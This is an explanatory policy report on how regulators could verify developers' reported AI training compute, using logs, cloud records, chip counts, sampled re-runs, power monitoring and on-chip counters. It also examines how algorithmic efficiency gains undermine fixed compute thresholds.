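Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run. The American example was Biden's order, which no longer applies, and the state laws that came after it do not require developers to report a figure.

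Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms on a four-step scale: usable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Those usable now mostly rely on existing records and equipment. Chips that count their own operations would provide the most direct check but still need years of work.

### Three questions behind one figure

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the American threshold. A verifier would want to know whether the total is right, or whether the run really took, say, 1.2 × 10^26. It would also want to know whether the developer declared every run, since an accurate report on one model doesn't show that no others were trained. And it would have to establish which model the compute produced, because compute thresholds apply to models, but electricity meters and invoices only record how much the machines were used.

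Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. An electricity bill can show that a data centre ran at full power for three months, but not whether the chips trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which American law would cover, or three models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, which it would not cover.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in a similar way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. Their verifier has to confirm that developers trained their declared models as claimed, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. (It also has to test whether the declared models comply with the applicable rules, which is separate from counting compute.) They point out that a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest part, because anyone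 with something to hide would exploit that part.

### Logs and invoices

An auditor can start with documents that the developer already has. Training logs typically record how many tokens the model processed, how many chips were running and when the run stopped for repairs. Using these logs and the model's design, the auditor can recalculate the training compute with both the architecture method and the hardware method.

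An auditor can use invoices to estimate chip-hours independently of the reported figure. If a developer paid $60 million for H100 time at $2 an hour, it bought 30 million chip-hours, which at 40 per cent utilisation is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A reported total of 4 × 10^25 would be consistent with the invoices, but the developer would have to explain a total of 10^25. These audits would mainly take auditors' time, and companies could arrange them now. A developer with its own data centres has no hourly invoices, so the auditor would have to work from chip purchases and electricity bills. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks.

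Invoices also show little about what the chips were used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company record this in a database covering all the computing it uses. An entry for a research job would include the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, the code and the datasets. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs by whether they helped to make AI more capable. It would then publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In one of the paper's examples, 64 per cent of a company's compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities, and 7 per cent is idle.

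The proposal is meant to slow AI development by moving compute away from AI research, and the disclosures would let a company prove it had done so. A week earlier, Lifland (2026) argued for the same kind of audited disclosure, ideally with government support, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Lifland reasons that almost any limit on AI research is hard to enforce if some of a company's compute is outside the audit.

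Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to look for loopholes. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. Any such figure depends on the database covering all of a company's chips, and on auditors being able to tell capability research from other work, a distinction they admit is hard to define crisply. Their 6 per cent estimate comes from reasoning about a proposed system, not from a trial. Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that they had published the proposal relatively quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

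Even if the estimate is right, an error of 6 per cent is small for a company's overall split but potentially very large for a threshold. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have about 53 million chip-hours a year in doubt. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours amount to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for seven training runs at the EU threshold. A developer with a million H100s would have enough computing in doubt for seven runs at the American threshold.

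The underlying database could be much more useful than the published split for checking whether a model exceeds the threshold. As proposed, entries for research jobs list any other jobs they started but do not have to name the model being trained. If they did, an auditor could add up the chip-hours of every job that contributed to a given model, including or excluding synthetic data as the law required. The auditor would still need utilisation figures to convert chip-hours into operations.

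### Records from cloud providers

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records of their use. To bill customers and detect fraud, providers already log the type and number of chips, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic. A regulator with this information could apply the hardware method without seeing the model, the data or the code. If it had to assume a utilisation, the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent would leave its total uncertain by a factor of three. The developer's own measurements would narrow that range, but the check would then not be fully independent.

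Ansari rates cloud records as usable now. A provider could also add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached some fraction of a threshold. Software can help identify the relevant customers. In one set of results that Ansari cites, classifiers used measurements such as power and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers trying to avoid detection.

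A cloud provider's records cover only what customers run on its own hardware. Amazon cannot see what a customer runs on Google's chips, so a regulator would have to combine reports from several companies to follow one large training run split between them. A developer with its own data centres keeps the records itself.

### Counting chips

The number of chips a developer has limits how much it can have computed. To find the limit, the verifier multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by the time available, assuming the chips were never idle. A company with 1,000 H100s could perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations a year in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit one. If it has no other chips, it could not have trained a model that took 10^26 operations that year. The verifier can therefore clear small companies with little effort and without relying on their logs.

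An upper limit calculated from the chips' capacity and running time works less well for large training runs. The chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the time they ran, while the detailed count for the training run was about 4 × 10^25. The upper limit alone would not have shown that Llama was below the American threshold.

Baker and colleagues suggest a more informative comparison, which they call compute accounting. The verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared training should have taken and compares the answer with the hours the chips were active:

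chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, which would take 26 million H100-hours at 41 per cent utilisation. The model card lists 30.84 million. The remaining 4.8 million hours, or 16 per cent of the total, would have been enough for another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Attention computation and hardware faults probably account for most of this gap, but a verifier would want to see the log of interruptions before accepting that. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilisation, which leaves less room for undeclared work. But an honest developer whose software runs slowly may then be unable to account for all its hours.

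All of this requires knowing where the chips are. Inspectors can count them in a declared data centre, and Ansari considers inspections usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends pairing rules on models with a duty to register any cluster above a certain speed or amount of chip memory. A registry could also track each chip from the factory onward. Ansari thinks this is possible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023.

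Chips already in use are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips, but it was limited to sites big enough to confirm from public sources.

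Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations and almost ten months to perform 10^26. Satellite imagery is therefore better suited to enforcing a ceiling well above today's thresholds than to finding every model at the EU threshold.

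Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures in a taxonomy of ways to enforce an international agreement. They divide the task into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside the system. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings and found that the proposals focused mostly on chips already under monitoring. They expect monitoring and chip tracking to remain workable if dangerous models come to need less compute, though at a higher cost. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

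### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier can also check a training run by repeating small pieces of it. Researchers proposed this idea, called proof of learning, in 2021, and Shavit adapted it to regulation in 2023. In Shavit's scheme, as Ansari describes it, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot does. The hashes go to a server that the verifier trusts during training, so later changes to the snapshots can be detected. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added tests for fabricated records, also in 2023.

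*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a procedure for checking one block of training. The verifier loads the parameters saved at the start of the block, along with the running figures that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter, and checks both against the recorded hashes. The verifier then repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and compares the results with the developer's. The two sets of results only have to agree within a set tolerance, because two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

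Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the verifier re-runs k blocks chosen at random, a share f of all blocks is false, and a re-run always exposes a false block. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the blocks are false, a verifier who re-runs 30 blocks has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier would need about 300 re-runs to reach 95 per cent. For a run divided into 10,000 blocks, 30 re-runs would take 0.3 per cent of the original compute, or about 10^23 FLOP for a model like Llama. Storage is a larger burden. One copy of Llama's parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 snapshots would take up about 8 million gigabytes, not counting the other figures that a re-run requires.

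This is the best available method for linking a total to a particular model. Each block has to begin with the parameters that the previous one ended with, so a complete record runs from the random numbers at the start of training to the finished model. The verifier can then use the architecture method to calculate the total, multiplying the number of steps by the operations in each step. If a company started from someone else's model, the record has to start there too, and the earlier training needs its own record. Operations that did not update the parameters, such as those for generating synthetic data, would need separate evidence. The record also does not cover other training runs.

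Ansari lists proof of training among the methods that need more research, because existing schemes rely on rules of thumb and nobody has shown that they are secure. The schemes also require the verifier to handle the developer's parameters and data. To address this, Shavit proposes a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

A cryptographic proof could in principle make the re-run unnecessary, by letting a developer prove that it followed a certain training procedure without revealing the model or the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, this is much harder for training than for inference, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before. For inference, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits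 to one model and can then prove that each answer came from it. Such a proof does not show how many operations the training used, but it could confirm that the model customers use is the one whose training record a verifier examined.

### Monitoring data centres from outside the chips

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data. Devices on the network can record a random sample of this traffic, and the verifier can compare it with the traffic the declared training run should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a system for showing that a cluster ran nothing undeclared. The recorded traffic would also provide raw evidence for checking the declared work. The proposal does not cover clusters unknown to the verifier.

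Baker and colleagues see network monitoring as a way to verify chips already in use, since technicians could retrofit some of the monitoring devices. The most thorough version would record all traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning the equipment that connects them. It might also take one device per chip. Nvidia was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so a worldwide system on that scale would need millions of devices. Using one device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

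Power use is easier to measure. A verifier can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy a chip consumes by the operations it performs per unit of energy. That rate varies with the type of calculation, the amount of data moving through memory, the temperature and the age of the chip. Baker and colleagues think that researchers could model these effects fairly accurately for any one kind of work, but the verifier would first have to know the kind of work.

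Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current flowing to a chip could reveal that it was training a model. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with an external coil and trained a detector only on the chip's permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches in which the chip was training a model, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

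It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, a data centre that monitored 10,000 chips separately would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips before anyone investigated. The method also depends on an honest, complete recording of the permitted work.

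Kimpson's detector is better suited to a ban on training than to a compute threshold, because it detects training but does not count the operations. Lui (2026) draws the same distinction between two kinds of agreement in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checking that training stays below an agreed number of FLOP is arguably harder than checking that chips only run permitted models, but a FLOP limit would allow some training to continue. An international agreement based on training compute would need the harder check.

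### Counters inside the chips

The most direct check would be a chip that counted its own operations and signed the result. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. They were designed for debugging software, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an uncooperative owner. The counters might be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies in its own country.

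Stronger designs exist as proposals. One would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such circuits would use the equivalent of about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works and that only an authorised party could renew, so the design could enforce a limit as well as count operations. Another design would enclose the AI chip with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could record the training data and type of training as well as the number of operations, which would help link the total to a model.

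Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Older chips without the mechanisms would remain in use unless their owners replaced them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

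Even a perfect counter of operations would give a different number from the one that the law requires. It would include work for customers, as well as the recomputation and failed experiments that the European Commission excludes. Regulators would still need the developer's logs to subtract these operations.

### Six layers

A determined enough developer or government could defeat any one of these checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each designed to detect a large violation independently of the others. They based the scheme on existing research and 18 interviews with experts.

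A reported figure could be verified through six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power, combined with re-running parts of the declared work. The other three depend on people. Governments could set up programmes for whistleblowers, interview a developer's staff, and use their intelligence services.

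The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. A large training run involves many employees who would know roughly how big it was, or would at least notice that a model was missing from the company's declarations. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google's on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, so that attending one would not mark someone as a whistleblower. They are unsure how well this would work against a small and loyal team, and they expect it to become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. Staff are also unlikely to be able to say whether a total was 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26.

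Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices those answers require do not exist yet, and few have been seriously tested. Their scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A training run the size of Llama's easily qualifies, but fine-tuning usually does not, even when it brings a model's cumulative compute over a threshold.

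| Check | Is the declared total right? | Was every run declared? | Which model did the compute produce? | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and invoices | Yes, if the records are accurate | Only if the logs cover every chip | Yes, if entries name the model | Auditors' time | Usable now |
| Cloud records | Roughly | Only for that provider's chips | No | Sharing and combining data | Usable now |
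| Chip counts | Gives an upper limit | Can reveal unexplained chip-hours | No | Inspections and a registry | Inspections now, registry soon |
| Re-running samples | Yes, for the training steps | No | Yes | Storage and a neutral cluster | Needs research |
| Network and power monitoring | Roughly | Yes, at monitored sites | Sometimes, from network data | Up to one device per chip | Early experiments |
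| Counters in chips | Yes, after subtracting excluded work | Yes, on chips that have them | Only in the more elaborate designs | New chips | Early 2030s at best |
| Reports from staff | Roughly | Yes, if somebody comes forward | Often | Low | Usable now |

Under domestic law, the evidence in the first three rows and the last row of the table could already provide a reasonable check on most developers. A company that reported 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 3 × 10^26 would have to explain a tenfold difference in chip-hours. The same evidence could not reliably distinguish 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26, so checking a developer close to the threshold would require a detailed audit of its logs.

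### Checking across borders

Much of the evidence for a compute total consists of trade secrets, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Developers already worry about showing these to an auditor in their own country, and a foreign government may have companies of its own that would benefit from the information.

One remedy is to release very little information. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the computers used for checking, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. For a compute threshold, the verifier only needs to learn whether the total was above or below it. Both sides would also inspect the monitoring equipment to make sure that it gives accurate readings and isn't used to spy on the developer. There are precedents for this kind of access. The United States and the Soviet Union told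 each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and the host country's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits.

A regulator may lack the legal power to check a figure when a model was trained in a foreign data centre. Suppose a Californian company trains a model on rented chips in the Gulf and sells it in Europe. The European Commission can demand documents from the company as a condition of selling there, but it needs the host country's consent to send inspectors into the data centre. If the cloud provider does no business in Europe, the Commission may also be unable to compel it to cooperate. Privacy law can also restrict what a provider may disclose about its customers.

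Ansari rates cloud records as a strong fit for domestic regulation, usable with reservations between two countries, and of little use for a treaty with many members. Counters in chips and proof of training get the highest rating for a treaty but are years from being ready. Physical inspection is the main check usable now that would also suit a treaty, but governments would have to agree to admit the inspectors.

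It would be simpler if regulators could rely on each other's audits, but they would need more than a shared threshold. An American auditor might correctly certify that a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out 2 × 10^25 for private synthetic data that the European rule includes. The Commission could not use that total, but it could use an audit that certified each part separately, for example 7 × 10^25 for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data. Each regulator could then add up the parts that its own law counts without first settling their legal differences.

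The second regulator would also need reason to trust the first one's auditors. It would want to know who pays them, whether they saw the original records, and whether it could ask them to check again if something seemed wrong. The licensed evaluators proposed in the FRONTIER Act could eventually meet these conditions for the largest American developers, but Congress would first have to pass the bill, and the evaluators' main task would be to judge safeguards.

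Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force as a possible model. Its member countries agree on common standards against money laundering and review how well each country applies them, which lets them coordinate without a formal treaty. For compute, peer reviewers could repeat a sample of another regulator's audits and publish how often they reached the same total. The comparison is imperfect because financial rules work through banks, while a developer with its own data centre has no such intermediary.

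Peer review might be enough between the EU and the United States. China and the United States would probably each want to examine the evidence themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they verified their nuclear agreements. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government without strong intelligence services could then trust the United States and China to check on each other, since each would have a strong reason to look for the other's violations.

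## How algorithmic progress changes what a fixed threshold catches

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers use more compute for training. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months. Developers have also found better training methods over the same years, so a model below the threshold can now do what once took a model well above it.

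The two trends produce opposite errors. Over time, a fixed threshold covers many models that are far from the most advanced of their day and misses models with the abilities that worried its drafters. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two trends in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

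The efficiency factor is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with a reference year's methods. Suppose methods become six times as efficient in a year, and a developer trains two models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, one in December 2025 and the other in December 2026. In 2025 terms, the second model has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but a law that counts operations treats the two models alike.

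OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Comparing OpenAI's models on that test, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, grows much faster than either one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to get about tenfold a year, and calls this estimate conservative. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow thirtyfold.

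### How researchers estimate efficiency

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose first author was Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The paper used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), its estimate is that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Most writers round the 2.7-fold figure to threefold.

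Ho has since pointed out that this work's statistical model wrongly assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

For a longer record than any one test could provide, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then related capability to compute:

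capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, using three generations of its Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

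e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

In other words, a given capability needs about a sixth as much compute each year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Across the three generations, the possible gains range from none to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

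*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, and argues that they describe different things. Two concern training and the third concerns the falling price of running a model, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Nearly all the estimates also miss much of post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The omission could be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

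In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Ho estimated the total gain, including post-training, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Sixfold is a reasonable working figure for the rest of this section, but it is too uncertain for a law to depend on.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies equally to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing individual innovations from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the ones they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design researchers commonly used for language before 2017. Multiplying the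 individual gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Their advantage increased with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attributed 88 per cent of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to just two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

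If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, and the measured rate depends on the architecture used as the baseline. For example, a series of growing mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers.

However, this is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and the study covers innovations only up to 2023. Ho thinks scale explains only part of the progress and attributes much of it to better training data, since capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

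If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a developer with a small cluster would gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, so dangerous abilities would spread to small training runs more slowly. A ceiling on compute would also hold back some algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, past some point, better algorithms add nothing without more compute. In that case, progress under a ceiling would stall until governments raised it. If most gains come from better data, a ceiling would slow progress much less.

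### Fifteen months between two thresholds

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in

12 × ln(10) / ln(g) months

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months. At threefold a year, this takes about 25 months. The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times the European one, 10^25. Suppose a capability first appears in a run just above the American threshold. At the sixfold rate, a run below that threshold could achieve the same capability almost at once, and a run below the European threshold could do so about 15 months later.

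The table applies four rates of algorithmic progress to the American threshold. The last column gives the compute that a model would need in December 2026 to match the capability of one trained at the threshold in October 2023, when Biden's order introduced it.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Months for a tenfold fall | Compute now needed for what took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 37 | 1 × 10^25 |
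| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | Threefold | 25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Sixfold | 15 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Tenfold | 12 | 8 × 10^22 |

The two smallest results are hard to take literally, because they assume that methods developed for very large runs work equally well in runs hundreds of times smaller. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls to the European threshold. Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposed in June, would restore about 15 months of coverage if algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, and about three years at the slowest rate.

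### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. Another 22 models might exceed 10^25, but there is too little evidence to tell. Epoch AI estimates that two of the listed models exceed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of.

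Algorithmic progress makes this list harder to maintain, because estimates based on test scores overstate the compute used to train efficient models. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its test scores.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90 per cent interval. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

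| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row counts only new models, while the other rows are cumulative. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 near the largest run.

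Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result, projecting that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. Both forecasts cover only models notable enough to enter Epoch AI's database, so they probably undercount models far below the frontier.

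At the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the forecasts could instead be too high. They assume that developers will keep using extra computing power for larger training runs, but most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If other companies also use better methods to save compute, fewer models than forecast will exceed the threshold, and some of the most capable models will fall below it.

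### Revising the figure

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold periodically. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for doing so. Updates have to be frequent. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold in two years, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews.

A regulator also needs a way to choose the new figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel use broad capability tests. If a model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. For example, if the first model to reach a certain score took 10^26 FLOP and a later one took 4 × 10^25, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^25, or somewhat lower to leave a margin for errors in the tests.

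This approach keeps the advantage of using a figure that developers know before training, and it relies on observed models instead of an assumed rate of progress. But the panel can act only after someone has trained a more efficient model, and it needs accurate compute totals from companies that often keep them secret.

Lowering the threshold repeatedly would eventually defeat one of its purposes, which is to spare small developers. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 4 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and 19 exceeded 10^24. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, the chip time for a 10^24 FLOP training run would cost only about $700,000. A law could still exempt small companies by revenue, unless it aimed to stop developers of any size from training a dangerous model.

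*The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that compute-based regulation will eventually become infeasible if efficiency keeps improving, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Problems would begin well before that, once small unmonitored clusters were enough. In a post, backslashN worries that this point may be close. The post explains that a proposal called Plan A assumed developers could safely publish their algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. The low totals for Claude make that assumption harder to defend.

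### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold moves automatically. Kumar and Manning describe one version in which a regulator looks up the largest model at the start of each quarter, and extra duties apply to any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the figure in advance, and the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already uses a relative definition for research, in which a model is "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

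With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list reach it. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would no longer be covered. If any company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and exclude most of the Claude models of 2026, although those models had not changed. An expensive run by one developer could thus exempt more efficient competitors from their duties.

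The case for a relative threshold depends on what makes a model risky. If the main danger is abilities that nobody has seen before, regulators should concentrate on the leading developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that the leaders' experience can also give everyone else time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. But an ability that helps someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when larger models exist. A relative threshold moves the wrong way for dangers of this kind, because it would rise about fivefold a year while the compute needed for the ability fell about sixfold. The ratio between the two would therefore grow about thirtyfold in one year.

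### Adjusting for efficiency

Legislators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, either by multiplying each developer's total by an official efficiency factor or by lowering the threshold at the same rate. This would account for algorithmic progress directly, but the efficiency factor is too uncertain. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At the ends of Ho's 80 per cent interval, it would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^22, a 625-fold difference.

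A single factor would also misjudge individual companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates industry-wide improvements from those specific to one developer. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it studied, while the compute needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by up to 61-fold. It concludes that a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute drove most progress at the frontier. Kaplan, by contrast, attributes recent gains mostly to algorithmic progress. Both could be right if Anthropic's methods have lately improved much faster than the industry's.

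A separate factor for each company would be fairer but harder to administer. A company's efficiency is among its most valuable secrets, and the company would have a reason to understate it. The regulator could work out the factor by testing the finished model, but by then the training run would be over.

### When countries revise at different times

Any of these remedies can leave countries with different thresholds, even when they agree on the aim. Suppose two governments both start at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and plan to lower the threshold sixfold a year, but one revises it every January and the other every second January. Throughout 2028, the first government's threshold is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the second's is still 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the first threshold and below the second. In January 2029, both thresholds fall to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model is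 above both.

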